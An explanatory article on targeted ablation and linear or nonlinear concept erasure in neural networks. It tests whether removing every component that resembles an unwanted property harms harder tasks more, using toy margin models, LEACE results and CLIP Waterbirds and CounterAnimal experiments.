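# Removing every part of a neural network that resembles an unwanted property: what else is lost as tasks get harder

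## The claim that only easy tasks survive this kind of removal

Targeted ablation is a way to remove an unwanted property from a trained neural network without retraining it. A researcher looks for the components that appear to carry the property and ablates, or switches off, all of them. A component is any internal part that can be switched off separately. The property might be a reliance on the background of a photograph, a reliance on gender when guessing someone's occupation, or knowledge of how to make a weapon. The practice is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, and the term appears in the subtitle of *Circuit Breaking* (2023).

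Components of a neural network rarely serve only one purpose. One that helps carry the unwanted property may also support an ability the researcher wants to keep, and the researcher may miss other components that carry the property. It is still unclear how often these problems make the method fail, and on what kinds of task.

### Marks's proposal and Greenblatt's reply

In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a LessWrong dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), the interpretability researcher Sam Marks proposed a use for the field that needs only a vague understanding of a network. Suppose a language model has one internal feature for "this statement is true" and another for "people believe this statement". The two agree on any statements that people can label reliably, so a classifier trained on those labels could rely on either, and its score would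 not show which. Marks suggested looking at how the model computes each feature and setting aside those that depend on reasoning about people.

Popular belief is a spurious cue here, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but the classifier should not use it. Marks cited as a precedent an experiment on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, in which researchers ablated the parts of an image classifier that seemed to respond to such cues.

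Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the idea was somewhat reasonable, provided the list of suspect components is short enough that ablating them all does little harm and complete enough that doing so removes the unwanted property. The list therefore needs few false positives and high selection recall. A false positive is an ablated component that the wanted ability needed and the unwanted property did not. Selection recall is the share of the components carrying the property that the selection caught.

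Greenblatt doubted that the plan would work on real networks and described one way it could fail. A researcher searching for "truth" might find about 30,000 features that all somewhat resemble it, with none matching exactly and the resemblance declining smoothly across the list. With no natural cut-off, the researcher would leave carriers of the property in the network if the threshold were too strict, or remove components that do other work if it were too loose.

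Marks had also asked why the bird experiment worked without a robust explanation of the network. Greenblatt guessed that the task was easy enough that "butchering a substantial part of the model is fine", and that ablating everything similar to an undesirable property would not usually be viable. Greenblatt thought redundancy might make such ablation harmless in some cases, but expected that with heavy redundancy, a search for components resembling the target would miss some of them. Greenblatt was not highly confident in this answer, and later added that LEACE, a method for mathematically erasing a concept from a network's internal activity, would probably have worked as well or better.

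This brief reply contains two claims, which can be true or false independently.

- **The easy-task claim.** Ablating every component that resembles an unwanted property leaves the wanted ability usable on easy tasks, and usually ruins it on harder ones. Testing this requires the same kind of removal on tasks of different difficulty, with a comparable measure of loss.
- **The missed-copies claim.** Where a network withstands such a removal because it is heavily redundant, some of the unwanted property has probably survived as well. Testing this requires a check for the property that does not depend on the method that selected the components.

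Redundancy means that several components carry the same information, so losing one changes the output little. Greenblatt doesn't specify what is redundant. Spare copies of the wanted ability explain why the network still works after the removal, but only spare copies of the unwanted property would explain why a search missed some of it. The missed-copies claim therefore makes the further assumption that both kinds of redundancy tend to occur together, which is plausible for a large network.

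Marks then developed the proposal into SHIFT, a method described in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024), and tried it on a classifier of biographies. In a later comment, Marks accepted that this task, too, had been easier than expected, because simply deleting certain words did well on it. Marks was also less confident that the method would work on more complicated tasks.

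### The parts of a network

Most of the networks at issue are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in a way that suits ablation well. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. An image model does the same with small patches of the picture. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the numbers and adds the result back in. At any depth, therefore, the list for a token equals its starting value plus everything the layers have added so far. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream.

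The network alternates between attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from some token positions to others and adds its output to the running sum. An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible answer and predicts the answer with the highest logit. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses the small GPT-2 design, which is far smaller than current models. It has twelve attention layers of twelve heads each and twelve MLPs of 3,072 neurons each, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

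Two common tools for finding out what information these parts carry are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's internal activity. It can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few units from a very large set. These units are called sparse autoencoder features, and many respond to something a person can name.

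A feature's label may not match what the network computes with. In the same comment thread, Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals from fifty variables, such as furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder might well return features for "giraffe" and "elephant", although the drawing part of the network never uses those categories. Marks answered with an experiment on Pythia-70m, a small language model. Sparse autoencoders trained on the real model gave much better-looking features than ones trained on a copy with randomised weights, where most features fired on more than a tenth of all tokens without any evident pattern. This is decent evidence that the features reflect something the network learned, but researchers who ablate features by label still risk targeting ones the network doesn't compute with.

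### What switching off means

A component always has some output, so a researcher who ablates it has to put another value in its place. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the three most common choices. Write f(x) for the component's output on input x:

- Zero ablation replaces f(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces f(x) with its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation replaces f(x) with f(x′), the output on a different input x′.

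Different ablation methods remove different things. A head's output can be split into its average and the part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the varying part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the dataset also matters, because mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the chosen inputs. If a researcher took the average over biographies of women only, a head that signals "female" would still signal it after mean ablation.

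Replacing a component's output with zero has a different problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, since nothing makes it a neutral state for a component, and an unusual value can act as a strong signal to later layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which is the loss of information that the component supplied, from spoofing, which is the harm done by the replacement. Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network into a state that never arose in training.

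To see how much of the usual measurement is spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. They tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences in which one named person gives something to another. For the median head or MLP, the best constant caused 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. None of these replacements carries information about the actual input, so the excess harm comes from spoofing alone. On this task, then, most of the measured harm from removing a typical component came from the value put in its place.

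If performance on a hard task collapses after zero ablation, the network may have lost a component it needed, or the task may be more sensitive to an unusual value in the running sum. A fair comparison between tasks must use the same type of ablation for each, and preferably repeat the test with a second type. The problem seems milder when researchers ablate weights, the network's stored parameters, instead of outputs. In Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small language model, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights with the overall mean of their matrix gave nearly the same results as zeroing them, because that mean is close to zero.

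Researchers must also choose whether to count an ablation's effects on later components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines two quantities. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the network's output when every later component recomputes its output from the altered running sum. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep the values they had in the intact network, so that only the ablated component's contribution differs. Because layer outputs add up, the direct effect is easy to calculate. It is the difference between the component's old output and its replacement, converted into logits while holding fixed the rescaling that the network applies to the final sum.

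A late attention head may have a large direct effect on the network's output, while an early head may have almost none and still matter a great deal because later components depend on what it computes. A researcher who selects components by direct effect can therefore overlook early ones that contribute to the unwanted property. Switching off the selected components still harms the wanted ability through their total effect, which includes their influence on later components.

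### Measuring the loss

Collateral damage is the loss of wanted ability that a targeted ablation causes. Studies mostly report it in raw percentage points. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, ablating the 0.1% of neurons most responsible for language tasks in the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points and on tasks from other domains by 0.4. Points are easy to read, but they mislead when tasks start at different heights above chance. A better basis for comparison is the share of above-chance performance that the ablation destroyed:

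collateral damage = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance)

On a question with two possible answers, guessing scores 50%. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% therefore removes 10 of the 45 points above chance, or 22%. A fall from 60% to 50% is also 10 points, but it removes 100% of the points above chance. With a hundred equally likely answers, chance is 1%, so the same fall from 60% to 50% removes only 17% of the points above chance.

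Raw points are biased against the easy-task claim. A two-answer task on which the intact network scores 60% can lose only 10 points before it reaches chance, so it may seem less affected than an easy task that drops by 15. Both figures are still worth having, because the corrected share is unreliable when the starting score is barely above chance. It divides by that small margin, so a random change of two points becomes a large percentage.

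Neither figure shows whether the selected components mattered more than others, which requires a comparison with a random removal of the same size. Oskin reports that removing thirteen particular components from the GPT-2-sized model changes a prediction, while removing thirteen at random does not. These components are single neurons and single channels of attention heads, so both removals are tiny. A network that still performs well after losing many components may not have lost the few that the task needed.

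### Four meanings of "hard"

Greenblatt called the bird task easy without saying in what respect, and a task can be hard in at least four ways.

A task may be hard because it has many classes. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories leaves more room for error than sorting them into two. A task with only two classes may be hard if the differences are slight, as when two species of warbler differ in a wing bar or the shade of the throat. A task may also require many steps, as a long calculation does, where each step uses the previous result and an early mistake carries through to the end.

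The remaining meaning of "easy" is a wide task margin, which depends on the network as well as the task. The margin is how far the correct answer's score is above the scores of its rivals, and it determines how much signal the network can lose before its answer changes. Researchers can measure it before ablating anything, and it need not match the other three kinds of difficulty. A task with a hundred classes of very dissimilar objects may have wide margins throughout. A question that seems to require a chain of reasoning may also have a wide margin if the network has memorised the answer.

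The bird task is easy in at least two of these ways. It has two classes, water birds and land birds, and the distinction between them is coarse. Its survival is little evidence about whether a task with many classes or many steps would survive, and a failure on one such task would not show which kind of difficulty caused it.

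## Why the same damage can cost more on a harder task, and why copies get missed

The toy model below illustrates how much each kind of difficulty would matter by itself. It treats an ablation as a fixed loss of signal and computes the effect of that loss on different tasks. Its numbers come from assumptions rather than from a real network.

### Many classes

Suppose a classifier scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is a random draw from a bell curve with variance 1. The mean score is 0 for wrong classes and d for the correct class, so d is the average task margin. With two classes, the classifier is right with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

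With more classes, the correct score must beat every rival at once. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016), in *How many faces can be recognized?*, derived a general rule for this case. Let u be the probability that the correct class outscores one randomly chosen rival on a particular input. It outscores k − 1 rivals with probability u^(k−1), and the expected accuracy with k classes is the average of that power:

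accuracy with k classes = average of u^(k−1), where u = Φ(z) and z is the correct class's score

A small difference in accuracy on a two-way choice can become a large one when there are many classes. If the correct class beats a random rival 99.9% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it beats all 999 rivals about 37% of the time. If it beats a random rival 99% of the time, only 0.9 percentage points less, it almost never beats all 999.

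Now let an ablation cut d from 3 to 2. The table gives the results, with losses calculated before rounding.

| Classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 13% |
| 10 | 90.2% | 67.4% | 22.9 | 29% |
| 100 | 67.8% | 32.3% | 35.5 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 41.2% | 12.0% | 29.1 | 71% |

The same loss of signal leaves the two-way classifier working well but ruins the 1,000-way one. The easy-task claim predicts this pattern, which appears even though the ablation did no more damage on the harder task.

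A large number of classes isn't enough to produce the collapse, however. If the margin starts at 6 and falls to 5, accuracy on the 1,000-way task drops only from 99.5% to 95.1%, a smaller loss than the two-way task showed in the table. Extra classes raise the margin the network needs to stay accurate, and the damage depends on how far its starting margin exceeds that. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) reaches a compatible result, that accuracy at any number of classes depends on a discriminability function, which the data and the classifier determine together.

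### Many steps

Damage also compounds over the steps of a long calculation. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the answer. Accuracy is then pⁿ. If an ablation lowers p from 99% to 97%, accuracy on a one-step task falls by 2 points, while accuracy on a fifty-step task falls by about 39 points, from 60.5% to 21.8%.

The ratio of the new score to the old one halves about every 34 steps, but a researcher who tested the ablated network only on single steps would see almost no harm. A network that is right 99 times in 100 may also seem reliable on each step, yet it is much less reliable on a task that requires fifty correct steps in a row.

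### Copies that the search missed

Similar arithmetic applies to missed copies of the unwanted property. Suppose a network holds ten copies and a search catches each one independently with probability 0.9. On average the search misses one copy, so its selection recall is 90%, but the chance of catching all ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In the other 65% of cases, at least one copy survives. For a 95% chance of catching all ten, the search would need to catch each copy with a probability of about 99.5%.

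How much a surviving copy matters depends on how the network combines the copies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three arrangements, named after logic gates:

- In an OR gate, any one input is enough. One surviving copy keeps the property at full strength.
- In an ADDER gate, the inputs' contributions add up. One surviving copy out of ten equal ones keeps a tenth of the property.
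- In an AND gate, every input is necessary. Removing one disables the rest, so incomplete recall does no harm.

The same search, with 90% recall, leaves a tenth of the property on average in the additive case but usually leaves all of it in the OR case.

OR gates are also the hardest to find by experiment. If a researcher ablates one input, the other keeps the output unchanged, so the ablated component looks irrelevant. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) demonstrates this problem in a one-layer transformer whose two attention heads form an OR gate. None of the three search methods in that paper found both heads.

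Chen and colleagues propose reversing the test. The usual test runs the network on a normal input and replaces one value with the corresponding value from an altered input. The reverse test runs the network on the altered input and restores one normal value. Either input to an OR gate can restore the answer by itself, so the reverse test detects both. However, it misses AND gates, which the usual test detects.

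They combined the two tests on GPT-2 small to find the connections between components that each of three language tasks depends on. When the two sets were the same size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the set found by the combined test did more harm than removing the set found by the usual test. That is good evidence that the usual test had been missing working parts. They also found that removing one input to a supposed OR gate barely changed the output, but this evidence is weaker. They had labelled a connection "OR" partly because the usual test failed to detect it, so the result follows partly from the labelling.

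Greenblatt was worried about a different kind of search, which looks for components that resemble the target. It could easily find both halves of an OR gate if they look alike, but it would miss copies in an unfamiliar form, such as knowledge of a photograph's background stored as colour or texture. Searching by resemblance and searching by ablation miss different things, so using both should catch more than either alone.

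### Redundancy in the ability and in the property

The missed-copies claim is based on the assumption that if the network has spare copies of either the wanted ability or the unwanted property, it tends to have spare copies of both. If only the property has spare copies, the ablation may destroy the ability and leave the property intact, which is the worst outcome.

Even if the assumption holds, a network's survival may be only modest evidence that the search missed copies. Suppose half of all networks hold one copy of the wanted ability and half hold ten. An ablation hits each copy independently with probability 0.5, and the network survives if any copy is intact. A network with ten copies survives 99.9% of the time, and a network with one survives 50%. A researcher who sees a network survive should therefore raise the probability that it has ten copies from 50% to 67%.

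Suppose also that the unwanted property always has as many copies as the ability, and that the search finds each copy of the property with probability 0.9. The chance that some of the property remains is 38% before the test and 47% after the network survives it. If the ablation was severe enough to hit each copy of the ability with probability 0.9, the chance after survival is 58%. If the two numbers of copies are unrelated, the chance stays at 38% for both ablations.

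Greenblatt's inference is strongest for networks that survive very heavy damage. It fails if the two redundancies don't match. Even in a large network, training might duplicate an ability the network uses constantly but store a rarely used fact only once.

### What LEACE removes

The search for components discussed so far may go wrong. LEACE, the alternative that Greenblatt suggested, needs no such search, so it is useful for studying how little damage a removal could do. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) take the list of numbers that a network computes for an input and delete whatever lets a linear classifier detect the property. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

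To succeed, the removal must make the average list the same for inputs with the property and inputs without it. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score on the group's average list. If the two average lists are the same, no choice of weights can give the groups different average scores, and under the usual training losses the classifier can do no better than give the same answer for every input.

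Many edits satisfy this condition, including replacing every list with zeros. LEACE makes the smallest one, measured by the average squared change. In the notation of He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, it is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where x is the original list, μ is the average list and Σ records how the numbers vary together. Reading from the right, the formula centres the list and rescales it so that every direction varies equally and independently. P then picks out the part that is correlated with the property. The formula converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a property with two values, this removes a single direction, out of 768 in the networks that He and colleagues tested.

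Removing a property can reduce accuracy on another task only slightly. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a network's representations of biographies, accuracy at identifying the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

LEACE doesn't require anyone to decide where to cut off a list of suspect features, so Greenblatt's 30,000 half-matching features aren't a problem for it. But it needs examples labelled for the property, including some where the property and the wanted label disagree. Marks's example has no such cases. If "true" and "people believe it" agree on every statement that people can label, erasing one also erases the other.

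### Why correlation makes erasure costly

When the property and the wanted label are only partly correlated, the harm from erasing the property is in between, and He et al. calculated its size. One of their tests used 19,237 chest X-rays. The wanted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. A lung had collapsed in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The difference, 0.77, is the strength of the association, β.

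A useful score for collapsed lungs should be higher on average for patients with tubes, because more of them have collapsed lungs. LEACE prevents this by making every linear score have the same average for patients with and without tubes. The scores of patients with tubes must therefore fall by βd relative to those of patients without them, where d is the gap in score between sick and healthy patients.

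This works like the loss of margin in the toy model. When a classifier compares a sick patient who has a tube with a healthy one who doesn't, the margin shrinks from d to (1 − β)d. With d = 3 and β = 0.77, the margin falls to 0.69, and the classifier ranks the pair correctly 68.7% of the time instead of 98.3%. Comparing a sick patient without a tube to a healthy one with a tube becomes easier, but there are fewer such pairs.

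The measured loss was large too. He and colleagues scored classifiers by the probability that they rank a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so chance is 0.5. For a linear classifier retrained on the erased lists, the score fell from 0.907 to 0.731, a loss of 43% of its above-chance performance. A small nonlinear network lost only 5%, falling from 0.918 to 0.897. The losses were far smaller on 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated. A formula using only measurements from before the erasure predicted most of the variation between pairs in the linear classifiers' losses.

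A better linear eraser can't always prevent the loss in task performance. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) that if two erasers delete the same directions, an unregularised linear classifier retrained on the output of either will make the same predictions, however large the rest of each edit is.

The choice of erasure method does matter if nobody retrains the final step, which is the case closer to ablation. Holsteg and colleagues tried to remove occupational stereotypes from Llama 3 8B while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Before erasure, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score multiplied the model's odds of choosing "he" over "she" by 19.0. LEACE cut this to 7.7, while their method, which protects a chosen label, cut it only to 13.4. Both methods cut the corresponding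 figure for stereotypes from 4.0 to below 1. So LEACE, which makes the smallest edit overall, did more harm than their method to the ability they wanted to keep.

### What remains after linear erasure

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. After He and colleagues erased facial attributes, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 at detecting them in new images, close to chance, but small nonlinear networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Most of the information remained in a form that linear classifiers could hardly detect.

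This is a serious limitation for a method applied in the middle of a network, because the later layers are nonlinear and may be able to use what remains. It also matters for the claim that copies get missed, because a linear probe can perform at chance while the property is still present. A fair check therefore needs a nonlinear probe as well.

*oracle leace*, a note from EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that a version of the method that uses each example's true label during erasure can even increase the information about the property available to nonlinear readers. He and colleagues saw something similar on the X-rays, where another method, which subtracts the average effect of the property, made the tube easier for a nonlinear network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

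It is harder to erase a property for nonlinear readers than for linear ones alone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods often erase incompletely and offer only limited guarantees. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that the best existing method left gender predictable 14 points above chance on biographies processed by a fine-tuned BERT, a small language model. Their own method brought it down to chance.

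The loss of accuracy varied with the network. When Akbari and colleagues used the more capable DeepSeek 7B model and gave the erasure method the profession labels, they removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on 28 professions. The loss was greater with BERT. Accuracy on a task with many classes can therefore hold up under thorough erasure if the network keeps the wanted and unwanted information well separated. This counts against a simple version of the easy-task claim, although the method trains a new encoder that protects the task, which ablation does not do. In a separate test on sentiment, the loss grew as they changed the data so that sentiment and the writer's dialect went together more often.

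Two results put a floor under the damage that any method must do. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a ceiling on what can remain once a property A has completely gone from a representation X:

information kept ≤ H(X|A)

Here H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains when A is known. With four equally likely inputs, two with the property and two without, X carries two bits of information. One bit identifies the group the input belongs to, so removing the property leaves at most one bit. The proof assumes that every representation belongs to only one group, and a method can reach this limit only if the groups' distributions match apart from relabelling. The result counts all information equally, so it doesn't show whether the lost part was useful for a particular task.

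*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) addresses the damage to related concepts directly, in diffusion models, which generate images. Let ε measure how much of the unwanted concept remains and γ the damage to its neighbours. The paper proves that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

where κ is the entanglement between the concepts and L is a constant. If κ is above zero, no method can achieve both perfect erasure and perfect preservation. Thirteen existing methods gave results consistent with this limit. The limit depends on entanglement and not on difficulty as such, so a hard task that shares little with the unwanted concept could escape lightly.

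### Where the toy model fails

The toy model assumes that errors are independent, but in real networks they probably aren't. An ablation might make a network fail at every step of a few problems and at no step of the others. In the extreme case, accuracy over fifty steps would fall from 99% to 97%, the same as for one step, a loss of 2 points instead of 39. Rival classes may also overlap. If only nine of 999 rivals are plausible for a given photograph, the task behaves like the ten-way one.

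Correlation also changes the chance of missing copies. If a search has a 90% chance of catching each of ten copies independently, the probability that at least one survives is 65%. If the copies are nearly identical, the search may catch or miss all ten together. The probability that any survive then drops to 10%, but when the search fails, all ten remain.

Floor effects can make a harder task look less damaged than an easier one. If the margin falls from 1 to 0, accuracy falls to chance on every task. That is a drop of 26 points on the two-way task, from 76% to 50%, but less than 2 points on the 1,000-way task, from 1.7% to 0.1%. In the earlier table, the 1,000-way task also lost fewer points than the 100-way task, despite losing a larger share of its above-chance accuracy.

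Later components in the network may also restore some of the lost signal. If they restore half, an ablation that would have cut d by 1 lowers it only to 2.5, and accuracy on the 1,000-way task falls to about 24% instead of 12%. The same process might restore part of the unwanted property. A harder task may also depend on more of the ablated components and so lose more signal than an easier one, contrary to the model's assumption that every task loses the same amount. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

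## Removing location heads and text-reading heads from an image classifier

The bird experiment that Marks and Greenblatt discussed used CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures moved each picture's list closer to its own caption's list and further from the lists of other captions.

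CLIP can therefore classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and runs it through the text encoder. CLIP then assigns a picture to the class whose sentence has the list most similar to the picture's, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Researchers can make the task harder by increasing the number of sentences, for example from two to a thousand, without changing the network, as a test of the easy-task claim requires.

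### Splitting a picture's representation by head

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied three sizes of CLIP, called ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H from smallest to largest. In these models the image encoder is a transformer. Alongside the patches of the picture it keeps one extra position, the class token, and the final list at that position becomes the picture's representation. Because every layer adds its result to a running sum, the representation is a sum as well:

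representation = starting value + contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all MLPs

Each of these terms has the same format as the text encoder's output, so a researcher can compare a single head's contribution with a sentence.

Most of the terms have little direct effect. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs in ViT-L with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also changed accuracy little, but including those four layers, which contain 64 heads, reduced it drastically.

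To find out what each of these heads responds to, they developed a procedure called TEXTSPAN:

1. Record the head's contribution for many pictures.
2. Compare these contributions with a pool of 3,498 sentences, written by ChatGPT, that describe general features of images. For each sentence, measure how much the match varies from picture to picture.
3. Keep the sentence with the largest variation. If a head's output matches "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" strongly for some pictures and weakly for others, the head is probably separating pictures by place.
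4. Subtract whatever lies along the chosen sentence from the recorded contributions and from the remaining sentences, so that the next choice has to account for something new.
5. Repeat until the head has the desired number of sentences, up to 60.

The sentences capture most of what the heads contribute. ViT-L still scored 72.8% on ImageNet when each head's contribution was reduced to the part along its 60 sentences and every other term was replaced by its average.

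Someone still has to turn the sentences into a label. This is easy for a head whose top five sentences mention Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul, but harder for another ViT-L head whose top five describe dogs, toddlers, a "serene waterfront scene", sport and a baby. A researcher who wants to remove every trace of water backgrounds might remove that head or keep it, and either decision could be wrong. Greenblatt's worry about lists without a natural cut-off therefore applies to 64 heads as well as to 30,000 features.

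### The Waterbirds test

The Waterbirds pictures show waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads by hand from their TEXTSPAN sentences, then mean-ablated the direct contributions of all heads labelled "geolocation" or "image-location". As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. All figures in the table are percentages.

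| Model | Worst group, intact | Worst group, best of five random removals | Worst group, location heads removed | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 → 83.8 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 → 84.2 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

Overall accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points after the removal, so bird recognition clearly remained usable. But the rise could hide some damage to that ability, because overall accuracy shows only the net effect of the damage and the gain from removing a misleading cue.

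The groups in which the background agrees with the bird are more informative, because the removal can't help them by taking away a misleading cue. In ViT-L, their accuracy hardly changed, going from 93.1% to 92.1% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 94.9% for landbirds on land. Waterbirds on water lost more in the other two models, falling from 86.1% to 80.5% in ViT-B and from 69.8% to 62.3% in ViT-H. These losses may be collateral damage, or the models may have lost the water as a helpful cue, and the accuracies alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

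The random control is important because worst-group accuracy on a two-way task can rise for reasons unrelated to location. For example, any change that shifts the scores towards "landbird" will help landbirds on water. On ViT-L, the best random removal gained 10.0 points, compared with 25.2 for the targeted removal. On ViT-B, it gained 6.7 points, compared with 11.9.

However, the best of five random removals overstates the typical effect of random removal. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports twenty random removals per model in a different test, where misleading words appeared in the pictures. On ViT-L, accuracy changed by −0.8 points on average, ranging from −45.3 to +11.7. If random removals on Waterbirds vary as much, much of the 10-point gain may be luck. Most of the targeted gain on ViT-L is probably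 real, but the smaller gains on the other two models are less certain.

The removal also damaged the network less than Greenblatt's word "butchering" suggests. Gandelsman's team removed only the heads' direct effects on the final sum. Also removing their influence on later components might have done more damage.

### How much of the background effect survived

Removing the heads cut the background's influence in ViT-L by about half. The intact model was 47.1 points more accurate on landbirds against land backgrounds than against water, and the removal reduced this gap to 22.0 points. For waterbirds, the advantage of a water background shrank from 26.9 points to 14.3. In ViT-B, the removal eliminated the gap for waterbirds but only reduced the gap for landbirds from 50.5 points to 36.8.

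The network kept working but also kept much of the unwanted property, as the missed-copies claim predicts. The figures don't show where the remaining influence came from. Heads with other labels may have carried background information, as may the MLPs and earlier layers. For example, a head that mostly responds to animals might also have learned that ducks tend to appear with water.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to five other image models, none of which has a text encoder. They first trained linear maps, kept close to rotations, to carry each component's contribution into CLIP's space. They then gave each component a continuous score for each feature, such as location or texture, because they found that one component often encoded several features and many components often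 encoded the same one.

The Waterbirds experiment mean-ablated the direct contributions of the ten components in each model that scored high for location but not for birds. Excluding components that scored high for birds guards against false positives, but it also lowers selection recall, because any component that carries both location and bird information stays in the network.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy | Share of worst-group errors removed |
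|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% → 74.4% | 72.7% → 79.0% | 48% |
| DINO | 80.0% → 91.1% | 90.0% → 93.8% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% → 97.8% | 98.3% → 98.6% | 33% |
| DeiT | 73.3% → 81.5% | 87.4% → 91.3% | 31% |
| Swin | 83.4% → 87.1% | 92.7% → 94.4% | 22% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% → 81.4% | 87.5% → 88.7% | 17% |

All six models improved, so the result isn't specific to CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured how redundant the wanted ability was by ablating layers one after another, from last to first. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy quickly dropped to zero. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were gone. MaxViT lost almost no accuracy when its last four layers were ablated.

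In MaxViT and Swin, which benefited least from the removal, single components also respond only weakly to any feature. That fits Greenblatt's expectation that a search will miss more of the property in a redundant network. But DINO is redundant too, and it benefited most. The larger models also lost a smaller share of their components, ten of about 156 in MaxViT compared with ten of about 65 in DINO. With only six models, this is weak evidence at most.

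### From two classes to a thousand

All these results come from a coarse choice between two classes. A more direct test of the easy-task claim comes from *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which applied the hand-labelled TEXTSPAN removal to a harder dataset, CounterAnimal, as a baseline for its own method. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the iNaturalist app, divided into animals in their typical habitat and animals against an uncommon background, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including many that never appear in the dataset.

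| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CounterAnimal, uncommon backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.7% → 62.3% | 72.1% → 76.7% | 54.8% → 52.6% |
| ViT-L | 44.5% → 61.8% | 72.3% → 78.5% | 66.1% → 62.5% |
| ViT-H | 50.3% → 58.7% | 69.5% → 71.5% | 72.7% → 71.4% |

The same kind of removal raised accuracy on the two-way task and lowered it on the thousand-way task in all three models. Greenblatt predicted this direction but a larger effect. The losses on the thousand-way task were only 4%, 5% and 2% of above-chance accuracy.

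A loss of this size would be hard to detect on Waterbirds. In the margin model, the loss of signal that lowers a thousand-way classifier's accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5% would lower the accuracy of a two-way classifier with the same margin by about a tenth of a percentage point. The Waterbirds result is therefore compatible with collateral damage that such an easy task would not reveal.

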